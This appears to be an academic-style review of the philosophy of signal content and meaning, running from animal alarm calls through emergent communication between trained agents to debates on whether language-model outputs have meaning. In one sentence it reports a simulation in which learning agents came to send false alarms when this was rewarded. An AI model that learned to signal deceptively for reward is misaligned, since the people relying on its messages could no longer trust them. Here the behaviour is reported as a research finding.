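Half of the 180 alarms occur when a predator is present, so an alarm raises the probability of a predator from 10% to 50%. Its content is $\log_2(0.5/0.1) = +2.32$ bits for "predator" and $\log_2(0.5/0.9) = -0.85$ bits for "no predator". Silence also has content, with −3.04 bits for "predator" and +0.13 bits for "no predator".

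Godfrey-Smith objects that this is the wrong list. A monkey deciding whether to run needs to know how likely a predator is, not how much that likelihood has changed. He suggests using the probabilities themselves, which for the alarm are 50% and 50%.

Either way, mistakes are a problem. Most people would call an alarm false if it sounds when there is no predator. But if its content is that there is a 50% chance of a predator, that content is correct even when there is no predator, because half of all alarms do come with one. Godfrey-Smith measures how far a signal's content is from the truth by $-\log_2 P(s \mid m)$, where $s$ is the actual state and $m$ is the signal. For the alarm, this is 1 bit whether or not there is a predator, so the measure does not distinguish a true alarm from a false one.

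Skyrms does allow for content that can be put into a sentence. If a signal reduces the probability of some states to zero, its propositional content is that the actual state is one of the others. The alarm rules out neither state, so it has no propositional content. If the sender never made mistakes, the alarm would mean "predator", but then it would never be false. Birch shows in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that no signal can have false content on this account. The sender would have to use the signal in a state it rules out, but a signal rules out a state only if the sender never uses it in that state.

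Birch rejects relaxing the definition to count a state as ruled out when its probability falls below, say, 1%. His reasons go back to the philosopher Fred Dretske. For example, a signal could make each of two claims 99% certain but both together only 98% certain, so it would carry each claim but not the two combined. No threshold would help with this alarm anyway, because "predator" and "no predator" are equally likely when it sounds.

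Skyrms also counts a signal as misinformation if it raises the probability of a state that isn't the actual one. This includes false alarms, but also an honest signal that a sender uses for exactly two states, because in either state it raises the probability of the other. Godfrey-Smith points out that such a signal is true but less specific than it might be, which he distinguishes from a half-truth.

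### Content from what keeps a signal in use

The alarm's informational content, as described so far, does not depend on whether the alarm helps anyone. It would be the same if the receivers ran towards predators. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, finds it surprising that Skyrms's analysis leaves out payoffs, since payoffs determine what is worth communicating.

In the 1980s, the philosopher Ruth Millikan put benefits at the centre of her theory. On her account, a sign's content depends on how the system that uses it responds, and on the conditions in which that response has been useful enough to explain why the sign exists. When a vervet monkey gives the snake call, other vervets run for the trees. This response has helped when there was a snake, so the call means "snake", even if most calls are mistakes.

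Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, turn this idea into a formula. They keep informational content and add functional content, which measures how much each state contributes to keeping sender and receiver behaving as they do. A signal has functional content only if some process of selection holds the system at an equilibrium and the receiver responds to the signal differently from at least one other. The calculation then goes like this:

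1. Find the best single act the receiver could choose if there were no signals. The average payoff from always choosing it is the baseline. Do this for the sender's payoff ($\bar v_s$) and the receiver's ($\bar v_r$).
2. Take the act $A$ that the receiver performs in response to the signal $M$. For each state $S_i$, work out how far each agent's payoff exceeds its baseline.
3. If both agents are above their baselines, take the smaller excess and multiply it by the probability of the state given the signal. Otherwise, enter 0:

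$$x_i = P(S_i \mid M)\,\min\big(v_r(A, S_i) - \bar v_r,\; v_s(A, S_i) - \bar v_s\big)$$

4. Divide every entry by their total, so that the entries add up to 1.

If the receiver responds to a signal in more than one way, the full version averages over its responses.

The alarm example needs payoffs before this can work. We will assume that the sender and receiver have the same payoffs, and ignore the second row of the table for now.

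| | Flee | Keep feeding |
|---|---|---|
| Predator, first version | 8 | 0 |
| Predator, second version | 1 | −7 |
| No predator, both versions | 3 | 4 |

In the first version, the best policy without signals is always to keep feeding, which has an average payoff of 3.6. Fleeing from a predator has a payoff of 8, so the entry for "predator" is 0.5 × (8 − 3.6) = 2.2. Fleeing when there is no predator has a payoff of 3, which is below the baseline, so the other entry is 0. After the last step, the content is ⟨1, 0⟩. The alarm means "predator" even though 90 of the 180 alarms are false, a result that the probabilities could not give.

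The second version subtracts 7 from both payoffs when there is a predator. This may be more realistic, since narrowly escaping a predator is hardly better than not meeting one. Fleeing still beats feeding by 8 when there is a predator and loses by 1 when there isn't, so every individual has the same incentives as before. But the baseline is now 2.9. Fleeing has a payoff of 1 when there is a predator, which is below the baseline, and 3 when there isn't, which is just above it. The content becomes ⟨0, 1⟩, so by this formula the alarm means "no predator" and is true only when there isn't one.

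This happens because the baseline averages over good and bad states, so a signal can look useless just because its users need it in bad states. One could instead compare how well the receiver does by fleeing with how well it would have done in the same state by responding as it does to silence. The alarm would then mean "predator" in both versions. With more than two signals, however, someone would have to choose which other response to compare against.

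Shea and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty. In some games with costly signals, sender and receiver reach an equilibrium that leaves both worse off than without signalling, so no signal has functional content. They suggest that a more local baseline might help, but do not choose one.

They also discuss a game in which a signal covers two states, and the response to it benefits only the sender in one state and only the receiver in the other. The signal then has no shared content, though it can have a different content for each agent. Merging the two states into one would restore shared content, but without a rule for when merging is legitimate, an analyst could make almost any vague signal look perfectly precise.

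Another of their examples has three equally likely states and only two signals, so the sender must use one signal for two states. The receiver's response to that signal yields a payoff of 7 in the first of these states and 4 in the second. Since the baseline is also 4, the signal's functional content is only the first state. By their definition, the signal is therefore false half the times it is sent, even though both agents are doing as well as they can. Shea and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they describe a later example, about dishonest courtship signals, as the first with false content.

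### Content from a better version of the code

Birch defines a signal's propositional content as the information it *would* carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to what the population actually does. In a separating equilibrium, the sender uses a different signal for every state. Birch doesn't rely on functions, because a sender can be working properly when it sends a false signal.

There are two such codes for the alarm. The sender could use it only when there is a predator, or only when there isn't. The first code would require changing the sender's behaviour by 10 percentage points in each state, and the second by 90. The first is nearer, so the alarm means "predator" and half of all alarms are false. If the sender's eyesight is too poor for a perfect code, Birch looks for the smallest change to the game that would make one possible, in this case better eyesight. Unlike functional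 content, this content is the same for both sets of payoffs.

A signal's content depends on how the analyst divides the world into states. Suppose the sender gives the alarm whenever it sees something large moving in the grass. If the states are "something large is moving" and "nothing large is moving", the population already has a perfect code, and the alarm is never false. Birch calls this the partition problem. He offers no solution, but notes that it affects every information-based theory of content. He considers counting two states as the same if every act has the same payoff in both. In nature, though, payoffs probably vary so finely that few populations would come close to having a signal for each state.

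Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, object that the nearest separating equilibrium may still be far from the sender's actual behavior. A sender might use signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, while in state 3 it sends signal 2 in 49% of cases and signal 3 in the rest. In the nearest separating equilibrium, signal 2 could stand for state 2. Birch would then have to say that signal 2 means state 2, although the sender uses it only in state 3.

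They propose looking at the contexts where sender and receiver have a common interest, and taking the signal's content from the equilibrium there. The word "wolf" doesn't get its meaning from the boy who cried wolf, and wouldn't even if most people who shouted it were lying. If behaviour in those contexts is close to a perfect code, the signal has the content it would have in that code. Otherwise, they use the equilibrium the agents actually have, so signal 2 means state 3.

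How well this handles false alarms depends on where they come from. Some birds give alarm calls when they find food, so that the others scatter and leave it behind. If all 90 false alarms were of this kind, leaving them out would leave only alarms that came with predators, and the content would clearly be "predator". If the false alarms are honest mistakes, they occur in contexts of common interest and are counted. The alarm then means "predator" only if the sender's behaviour is close enough to perfect, and Skyrms and Barrett don't say how close that is. The sender here is right 90% of the time in each state, but half of its alarms are wrong.

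None of these accounts requires the sender to intend anything. In one of Skyrms and Barrett's simulations, simple urn learners developed an alarm code and then usually learned to give false alarms when doing so earned a reward.

### Describing and directing

The alarm could mean "there is a predator" or "run". Skyrms's formula can help here because it also works for acts, with the receiver's possible acts in place of the states. If the receiver flees at every alarm and never otherwise, it flees 18% of the time, so the alarm carries $\log_2(1/0.18) = 2.47$ bits in favour of fleeing. The alarm carries only 0.74 bits about states on average, when each entry is weighted by the state's probability given the alarm.

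In a perfect code for Lewis's basic game, the two amounts are equal. Each signal goes with exactly one state and one act, so nothing marks it as a description rather than an instruction. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* calls such meanings hybrids. Millikan thought that simple signs generally describe and instruct at once, and called them "pushmi-pullyu" representations.

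The philosopher Kevin Zollman added a second receiver to separate the two jobs. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes the resulting test, in which a signal is indicative if it carries perfect information about the state but not about the act, and imperative if it carries perfect information about the act but not about the state.

Suppose a sender signals two robots when a parcel arrives at the front or back of a building. If it arrives at the front, robot 1 should fetch it while robot 2 recharges, and if it arrives at the back, they should swap jobs. The sender could send both robots one signal for "front" and another for "back". Each signal would then identify the state, but the robots would respond to it differently. Or the sender could send one signal to the robot that should fetch and another to the robot that should recharge. Each signal would then identify an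 act, but the "fetch" signal would occur whether the parcel was at the front or the back.

This test works for the robots only if the analyst ignores who receives each signal. A "fetch" sent to robot 1 shows that the parcel is at the front, so an analyst who tracks the addressee gets perfect information about both the state and the act. The test also classifies the alarm as an imperative, since the receiver always flees but there is a predator only half of the time. If the sender's eyesight improved until it made no mistakes, the alarm would carry perfect information about the state too and would stop being an imperative, which seems odd when only the sender's eyesight has changed.

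Information about acts also doesn't show that a signal directs anything. The receiver with its own camera ignored the symbol, but the symbol still carried a full bit about the receiver's report. *Signals that make a difference* argues that signals can help to explain their own stability only if they make a difference to acts, so it proposes a causal measure. An analyst who wants to call a message an instruction therefore needs a perturbation test as well as a log.

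Simon Huttegger earlier proposed that whether a signal is imperative or indicative depends on which agent has to deliberate. If the sender works out what to do and the receiver just does it, the signal is imperative. If the sender passes on what it saw and the receiver works out what to do, the signal is indicative. Chen reports the objection that linguists don't identify commands this way. But the proposal has some appeal for networks, because an analyst can use probes to investigate whether the sender's or the receiver's layers compute the right act.

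In Chen's own model, messages have two parts. One part indicates something the sender has seen. The other indicates whether the receiver can decide what to do from that alone or must combine it with something it can see for itself. Chen treats the second part as a marker, like the grammar that distinguishes "Close the door" from "The door is closed". In simulations, about a third of the pairs that found a perfect code developed such a marker. The others used codes in which some symbols did not track any single property, much like the first symbol in Protocol 2.

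### Signals in trained networks

Shea and colleagues leave open what kind of selection holds a system at equilibrium, so for a trained network it could be training. REINFORCE works much like Skyrms's urns, and LaCroix notes that the average behaviour of simple urn learning is equivalent to the replicator dynamics. The equivalence doesn't extend exactly to deep networks, where learning about one input also changes the response to others, but the basic explanation is the same. Agents send and respond to a message as they do because doing so was rewarded in certain states.

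Functional content is easier to work out for networks than for monkeys. The reward function provides the payoffs, a log records how often each state occurs with each message, and an experimenter can feed the receiver any message and observe the response. To check for an equilibrium, the experimenter can train each agent a little further while keeping the other fixed. If neither improves, they are probably at or near equilibrium. The reward function also provides a principled way to divide the world into states, since a designer's list of payoffs is finite.

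By this standard, the messages that Lowe and colleagues' agents sent in matrix games had informational content but little or no functional content, because the receivers responded in almost the same way to every message. A popular signal can also lack functional content. If copying fully explains why "Scout" was common in wiki usernames, the word has no functional content, because no state of the world helps to keep it in use.

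The baseline problem is also more serious for networks, because designers choose the zero point of a reward more or less arbitrarily. One designer might give 8 points for an escape and 0 for a capture, while another might give 1 and −7. On average, both rewards push the agents towards the same protocol, but the original formula would assign opposite contents to the alarm signal.

Training can also leave a message's content undetermined. In the earlier example, birds always appear in front of the sky, so both were present whenever the message was rewarded, and nothing in its history makes its content "bird" rather than "sky". When the sender later uses the message for an empty sky, there may be no fact about whether it is false. Birch mentions this kind of indeterminacy as a well-known problem for theories based on function.

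Suppose designers train two networks on the alarm game, where predators are present 10% of the time, and then use them somewhere predators are present only 1% of the time. The sender makes mistakes at the same rate as before, but the share of alarms that come with a predator falls from 50% to 8.3%. The alarm's content in Skyrms's sense still rises from +2.32 to +3.06 bits for "predator", because the alarm now raises the probability of a predator by a factor of 8.3 instead of 5. An operator deciding whether to trust the alarm should use the 8.3% probability, as Godfrey-Smith's objection suggests.

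The effect on functional content depends on whether the networks are still learning. If they are, the receiver will tend to stop responding to the alarm, because its average reward after an alarm is now 3.67 for feeding and 3.42 for fleeing. Once it responds to the alarm and to silence in the same way, neither has functional content.

If the designers have frozen the networks' weights, the receiver will keep fleeing. Millikan bases a signal's content on why the signal evolved. For these networks, the equivalent would be their training, so the alarm still means "predator" and eleven out of twelve alarms are false. Godfrey-Smith bases content on what maintains the signal now, because signals can change their meaning over time. In a frozen network, the alarm persists only because nobody is updating the weights, not because reward maintains it, so on a strict reading of his view it has no functional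 content. Millikan's view is more useful here because it explains why the receiver runs from predators that aren't there.

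## Does interpretation require crediting the agents with intentions?

Theories of informational and functional content give an alarm content even if the sender doesn't mean anything by it. Many philosophers think these theories leave out what makes language meaningful. Grice founded their tradition in *Meaning* (1957) by distinguishing natural from non-natural meaning. Spots can't mean measles in the natural sense if the patient doesn't have measles. But three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake and it isn't. Grice thought that non-natural meaning depends on what somebody, here the conductor, means by the signal.

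The alarm in the predator example can't mean "predator" in the natural sense, because half of all alarms occur without a predator. If the sender is a set of urns, the alarm can't mean "predator" in the non-natural sense either, because nobody means anything by it. Grice didn't claim that every use of the word "mean" is clearly natural or non-natural, and one can read the theories of content in the last section as attempts to describe the cases between the two.

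### What a communicative intention involves

Grice began by rejecting a causal theory on which a sign has non-natural meaning if people tend to produce it when they have a certain attitude and if, through conditioning, it tends to produce an attitude in others. His counterexample is that people put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and anyone who sees them do it will conclude that they are going to one, but putting on the coat isn't a way of telling people about the dance. Positive results for both signalling and listening establish roughly what the causal theory requires, a learned link at each end of the channel, but on Grice's view that isn't enough for non-natural meaning.

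His own analysis has three conditions:

1. The sender intends the message to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief.
2. The sender intends the audience to recognise this intention.
3. The sender intends the recognition to help produce the effect.

Somebody who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to suspect that man, but meets only the first condition, because the plan depends on the detective not noticing this intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly wants her to believe that John is dead, but he fails the third condition because the head would convince her whatever she thought he intended. A photograph of a man being too familiar with somebody's wife would also make the husband suspicious even if he had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would make him suspicious only if he took it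 as an attempt to tell him something, and not as a doodle.

Grice also says that recognising the intention must give the audience a reason to respond, not just cause the response. If a man blushed automatically whenever he recognised that a certain grunt was meant to make him blush, the grunt still wouldn't mean anything.

In a basic referential game, training adjusts the receiver so that it chooses the blue circle when it receives "ba". One can explain this without supposing that the receiver recognises any intention, so "ba" is like the photograph rather than the drawing. Language-model agents are a harder case. They have learned from text in which people often work out what others are trying to do, so a receiver might respond differently depending on what it takes the sender to intend.

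### Why words might need intentions

Grice's conditions concern what a speaker means. A stronger claim is that the words themselves have no meaning on a particular occasion unless the speaker has the right intentions. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the case for this claim before arguing against it. In "He noticed a weird racket in the closet", "racket" could be either of two unrelated words, one for sports equipment and one for a noise. The philosopher David Kaplan held that the speaker's intention decides which word it is. In "That goes back there", the speaker's intention seems to pick out the object and the place.

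Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that an output has a literal meaning only if certain kinds of intentions lie behind it, and that large language models can't plausibly have those intentions. They conclude that the models' outputs are meaningless.

For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation. Other sentences have several possible readings even when each word is clear. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red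 glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either.

The argument also applies to unambiguous words. Any string of sounds or letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker to one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that selecting the convention requires intentions and beliefs about the language. Speakers still can't make words mean anything they like, because the audience must have a chance of understanding.

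These intentions don't have to be conscious. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to output behaviour. Sita implicitly intends to talk about an animal because a thought about an animal leads her to speak.

### Do the models lack them?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for the second premise. A language model breaks text into pieces that often aren't meaningful units, and it learns to predict the next piece. The same kind of network can process protein sequences, and nothing in the vectors marks them as language. They also say the model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.

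This last point applies only to the model's first step. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that later layers replace each word's initial vector with one that depends on the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models distinguish fine-grained word senses in this way.

Another of their arguments is harder to answer. Suppose a community speaks a language with English grammar but very different meanings, and its texts have the same statistical properties as English texts. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English, so its outputs don't seem to depend on what the words mean.

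That argument doesn't apply to a sender that receives photographs of what it is signalling about, because photographs of different things would have changed its input and therefore its training. It does apply to the many laboratory games in which the sender receives each object as a list of numbers. The experimenter calls the first number "colour" and the second "shape", but the agents would have learned the same code if the numbers had stood for the properties of wines.

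The definition of implicit intentions also has a problem. If any connection from an internal representation to output counted, the senders in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games would have intended to announce their actions, although the announcements were a side effect of actions and messages sharing a layer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that a speaker also needs beliefs about what its expressions mean and how others will take them. That requirement rules out the accidental announcements, but it also means that finding a representation that drives a message isn't enough to establish an intention.

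*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a less demanding notion of intention. It defines a communicative intention as a representation of information to pass on to others so that they will act in ways that serve the communicator's desires. One of the paper's examples is a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the ratings. A single unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive. Holding that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews, respectively.

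Even on this notion, the intention need not belong to the network as a whole. Andreas trained a small network on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets conflicted. The network's articles contradicted one another, but a simple probe could identify the type of author behind an article with 98% accuracy. Setting the network's initial state to the first group's average made it produce that group's statements 89% of the time. Andreas concludes that the network has no communicative intent of its own but can act like an author who does. If this is right, two agents running on the same language model could have different intentions because their contexts differ, so it would be a mistake to ask what "the model" intends.

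### Reference through history

One reply to the first premise is externalism, the view that a word's reference depends on where the word came from, not on what its user has in mind. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate it with Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel proved this, so Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is false and describes somebody else. But when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, because his use of the name goes back through other people's uses to Peano himself. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would lack this connection and so would not refer to anybody.

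A language model's training text has this kind of history too. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model refers depends on whether it belongs to the relevant speech community, not on whether it has experience of the world, though they don't claim to have shown that models refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that inheriting a name requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of a man who hears people talk about the emperor Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark. When he calls the aardvark "Napoleon", he isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some lightweight, unspoken intention of this kind may be necessary and leave open whether models have it.

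Two networks that invent "ba" have no earlier use to inherit. Kripke pictured a name's history as starting with a baptism, in which somebody decides what to call by that name, and this sounds like an intention. Grindrod cites the philosopher Emma Borg's point that speakers' intentions might be needed to set up a convention but not each time somebody follows it. That would help with a chatbot but not with an emergent protocol, which has to be set up from nothing. However, Skyrms's urns show that a signalling convention can start through reward alone, so an externalist could let training take the place of the baptism.

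Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed a version of externalism that doesn't require a community. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, it holds that a system can refer to whatever was the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. This account is easy to apply to communicating agents, perhaps too easy. If a sender used one symbol for brighter photographs, and most of those showed polar bears, the dominant source might be polar bears even though the sender had only compared brightness. If every photograph of a bird also showed the sky behind it, a symbol used for those photographs might have no single dominant source.

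Externalism works better once other agents take up a protocol. In the GlossoGen experiments, newcomers learned an existing code from use, so their "@D8fB" goes back to the first agents' use much as Luke's "Peano" goes back to Peano. Ordinary words present the opposite difficulty because they have too much history. When Qwen agents called a featureless object "red", the word's history led back to a colour, but its local use picked out the object. An externalist would have to say that these agents had coined a new word spelled like the old one.

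### Meaning without a speaker's intention

Grindrod argues that language models' words could still have meaning even if the models fail philosophers' tests for mental states. He adapts two theories of linguistic meaning to support this.

The first comes from Gareth Evans, who distinguished between producers and consumers of a name. Producers can recognise and interact with the thing named, so they can add to what the community knows about it. Consumers only draw on that shared information, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers, although Evans himself required speakers to show an intention to take part in the naming practice. A model trained only on text could never be a producer. The sender in a referential game could be one, since it sees the target, but success in the game wouldn't make it a producer of names for dogs, because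 a producer has to recognise the thing and Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents did very well even with random noise.

The second theory, Millikan's, when applied to words, says that a particular use inherits its meaning from the word's history of usefulness, whatever the speaker is thinking. Grindrod argues that training makes a language model sensitive to the reasons people used a word before, so those reasons help explain why the model produces it. The ants are not sensitive to those reasons.

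Millikan's theory applies well to invented protocols. One of her main examples, the dance that directs bees to nectar, doesn't depend on a human community, and training can provide the history that functional content requires. Grindrod's argument applies less well, because it relies on language models joining an existing linguistic system, which agents that invent a protocol don't do. But he doubts that language models have mental states about the world partly because their basic training rewards only the prediction of words. Agents rewarded for finding a treasure or pointing to the right object don't have that problem, so they have a better claim than chatbots to functions that involve the world.

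Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise for human speakers too. If a quiz contestant means to say "cats" but says "Rats belong to the family felidae", the answer is meaningful but false, and it loses the point even though the contestant never intended to say "rats". Similarly, if a doctor writes the text "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to remind a child about school but sends it to a nurse, a nurse who then tests a patient can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

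On their account, which word a speaker has used depends on which entry in the speaker's mental dictionary the brain selected, and on that entry's history. This could also explain Sita's case, since her brain presumably selected the entry for the animal. So the judgment that she said something false doesn't show that intentions are necessary.

Stone and Stojnić also argue that rules of discourse, not intentions, determine what pronouns refer to. They use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". But if listeners were simply looking for what the speaker intended, they should easily settle on Thatcher, which would be a sensible reading. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the parallel between the two clauses forces the pronoun to refer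 to Reagan.

An emergent protocol can have rules that determine what a symbol stands for. In Kottur and colleagues' game, the question determined what the answerer's symbol stood for, so the symbol could be interpreted without appealing to the answerer's intentions.

The other half of the account, about the history of words, doesn't transfer to codes invented from scratch. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though it doesn't intentionally follow the rules. But chess existed before the program, while two networks that develop a code create its rules and signals together. The account does allow for new words, whose reference depends on the circumstances in which they arise. This covers "clean null" and "cold hands", which agents coined within English, but extending it to "ba" would require a further argument about how a first convention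 begins.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981) takes a middle position in *True Believers*, arguing that crediting a system with beliefs and desires is a way of predicting it. One can predict an alarm clock from the physics of its parts (the physical stance), but it is usually easier to assume that it will ring when set to ring (the design stance). In the intentional stance, one treats a system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really is a believer.

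The obvious objection is that this makes belief too easy to attribute. Dennett himself says the strategy works for thermostats and clams, and even for lightning, which "wants" to find the best way to the ground. One could just as well predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to stay there.

Dennett replies that crediting the lectern with purposes adds nothing to the predictions we could already make, a point discussed in the blog post *The Intentional Stance* (2014). Crediting people with purposes adds a great deal. He imagines a Martian who can trace the physical path of everything on Earth but would miss a real pattern because it doesn't think in terms of beliefs and desires. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, he says that an ordinary human prediction about what somebody will do would look miraculous to the Martian.

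The blog post objects that Dennett can't claim both that being open to this kind of interpretation is enough to make something a believer and that some objective fact decides when the interpretation is justified. He would reply that the success of the predictions is an objective fact. That is reasonable, but whether the interpretation is justified then depends on which alternatives one compares.

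With trained agents, we can compare the predictions of the intentional and design stances. If Lowe and colleagues' senders wanted to tell the other player what they were about to do, they should have stopped signalling when every message was scrambled before it arrived during training, since the signals could no longer inform anybody. They kept signalling, as the shared-layer explanation predicts. The design stance predicted their behaviour better, so by Dennett's standard there was no reason to attribute the desire.

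Similarly, with the urns, we can predict which signal a sender will usually send by saying that it "wants" the receiver to choose correctly, but we can predict both the usual signal and the error rate by counting the balls.

With the agents in SaveVeyru, the comparison could easily favour the intentional description instead. If we assume that the stranger wants to save the patient and believes the doctor can help, we can predict that it will report new symptoms, even in wording it has never used. Nobody could make this prediction by inspecting billions of weights, though a simpler rule about how the model continues such conversations might predict it equally well. Even if the intentional description predicted better, that would support only the attributions that improved the predictions. A goal of saving the patient is a much weaker attribution than an intention that the doctor recognise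 the stranger's intention.

### Disputes about words and disputes about evidence

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with Stone and Stojnić that there are strong reasons to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, but the two pairs disagree about whether words need such intentions. Their evidence is about people, such as how we judge slips of the tongue, so more data about chatbots would not settle the disagreement. Cappelen and Dever, by contrast, hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with its own beliefs and desires. Experiments could narrow that dispute because it is partly about what goes on inside models, but it is also about how much a state must do to count as an intention.

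Research on emergent communication often uses "meaning" in a sense that doesn't require intentions. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes messages as meaningless at first and gaining meaning through repeated trials and optimisation. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) notes that researchers have usually simplified meaning to a mapping between symbols and things. Someone who follows Grice in defining meaning by a speaker's intentions could accept every measurement in such work and object only to the use of the word "meaning".

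The practical tests are therefore less controversial than the theories. All the parties can accept measures of signalling, listening and compositionality as they stand, because these concern associations, effects and patterns. They differ over what else an interpreter needs before announcing what a message means:

| Position | Further evidence needed for a claim about meaning |
|---|---|
| Intentions are necessary (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Evidence that the sender has the right intentions and beliefs |
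| History fixes reference (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Where the symbol came from and whose use it continues |
| Function fixes meaning (Millikan, as Grindrod applies her) | What the symbol did for its users while it was becoming established |
| Convention fixes meaning (Stone and Stojnić) | The history of the expression and the rules of the surrounding exchange |
| Attribution has to predict (Dennett) | For claims about beliefs or goals, a comparison with simpler explanations |

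The parties disagree more about grounding tests. These tests show what a symbol currently correlates with, which for an externalist may not be what it means. A test on Luke's use of "Peano" would link the name to Gödel, the person who proved incompleteness. An externalist or a follower of Millikan would also want to test the situations in which the agents learned the symbol. Dennett could accept a grounding test unchanged as evidence of what the sender can tell apart.

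Hattiangadi and Schoubye would ask for the biggest change to translation. They call the meaning that people read into a chatbot's output "ersatz", because readers are in effect pretending that a competent speaker produced it, but they think this pretence is often useful and can lead to knowledge. On their view, an analyst could keep a glossary in which "ba" stands for "blue circle", but it would be a tool for making inferences, not a record of what the sender said. Belief matching needs no such change, since it only concerns what a listener could infer from the message.

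## What evidence would show that a message was sent with intent?

Biologists faced this question long before anyone trained networks to signal. When a vervet monkey gives its leopard call, the others run for the trees. Biologists have argued for more than 40 years about how far their evidence supports the claim that the caller was telling the others about a leopard, and most of their arguments also apply to AI agents.

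### Playing back an alarm

A monkey that runs up a tree after a leopard call may have seen the leopard. To rule this out, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler played recorded calls from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator was present (*Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, 1980). They ran 88 trials in Kenya and filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and after each call. The table shows the number of trials in which at least one monkey on the ground responded in each way.

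| Call | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

Each call had its own typical responses, although in most of the leopard trials no monkey ran up a tree. Changing the calls' length or making them equally loud didn't remove the differences, so the monkeys weren't just reacting to how alarmed the caller sounded.

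A playback is a perturbation test, so a positive result is good evidence of listening. It can't show what a caller means, because the monkeys ran from sounds played by a loudspeaker, which has no intent.

Ducheminsky (2013), in *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys*, repeated the playbacks in South Africa and got much weaker results. Of 154 monkeys, 22 made the right kind of escape for the predator, 18 made the wrong kind, and 114 didn't try to escape. The most common response was to look towards the loudspeaker. These groups were almost twice as large as the Kenyan ones, so the monkeys tended to be further from a caller, and Ducheminsky found that distance made escape less likely. Both results may be right for their own settings.

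### Functional reference

In the early 1990s, Marler and others began to describe such calls as "functionally referential". The term was meant to capture the fact that the calls work somewhat like words, while leaving open what happens in the caller's mind. According to Scarantino and Clay (2014), in *Contextually variable signals can be functionally referential*, the standard definition has two criteria. For a call to refer to eagles,

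1. eagles must reliably lead to the call, and little else may do so;
2. the call must reliably make receivers respond in a way that suits eagles, even with no eagle and no other clues around.

With AI agents, an analyst can check the first criterion with a grounding test and the second with a perturbation test.

Vervet calls may not fully meet the first criterion. Fischer (2020), in *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now*, reports that a statistical classifier matched 98.7% of female vervets' alarm calls to the right predator. When the researchers added similar-sounding calls from fights, accuracy fell to 71.4%, mainly because eagle calls and aggressive calls overlapped. Analysts can likewise overestimate how specific an AI agent's symbol is if they record it only in the situations that interest them.

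Drew Rendall, Michael Owren and Michael Ryan objected in 2009 to the idea that animal signals convey information. According to *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication* (Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues, 2010), the three argued that the sudden onsets and chaotic sounds of shrieks and screams act directly on the listener's nervous system. In *Redefining animal signaling*, Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010) add that talk of encoded information is a metaphor that leaves both "information" and "encoding" undefined.

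Seyfarth and colleagues reply that receivers would evolve to ignore a signal that on average gave them no useful information. They also describe an experiment that is hard to explain by sound alone. Diana monkeys usually give their own leopard alarm when they hear a leopard growl, but not if they have already heard another Diana monkey's leopard alarm from the same area. After an eagle alarm, they respond to the growl as usual. A growl and a leopard alarm sound very different, so the monkeys presumably connect them because both indicate a leopard. In *Animal Signals Carry Information Without Encoding It*, Scarantino agrees with the critics that animals don't encode messages, but argues that a signal can carry information anyway.

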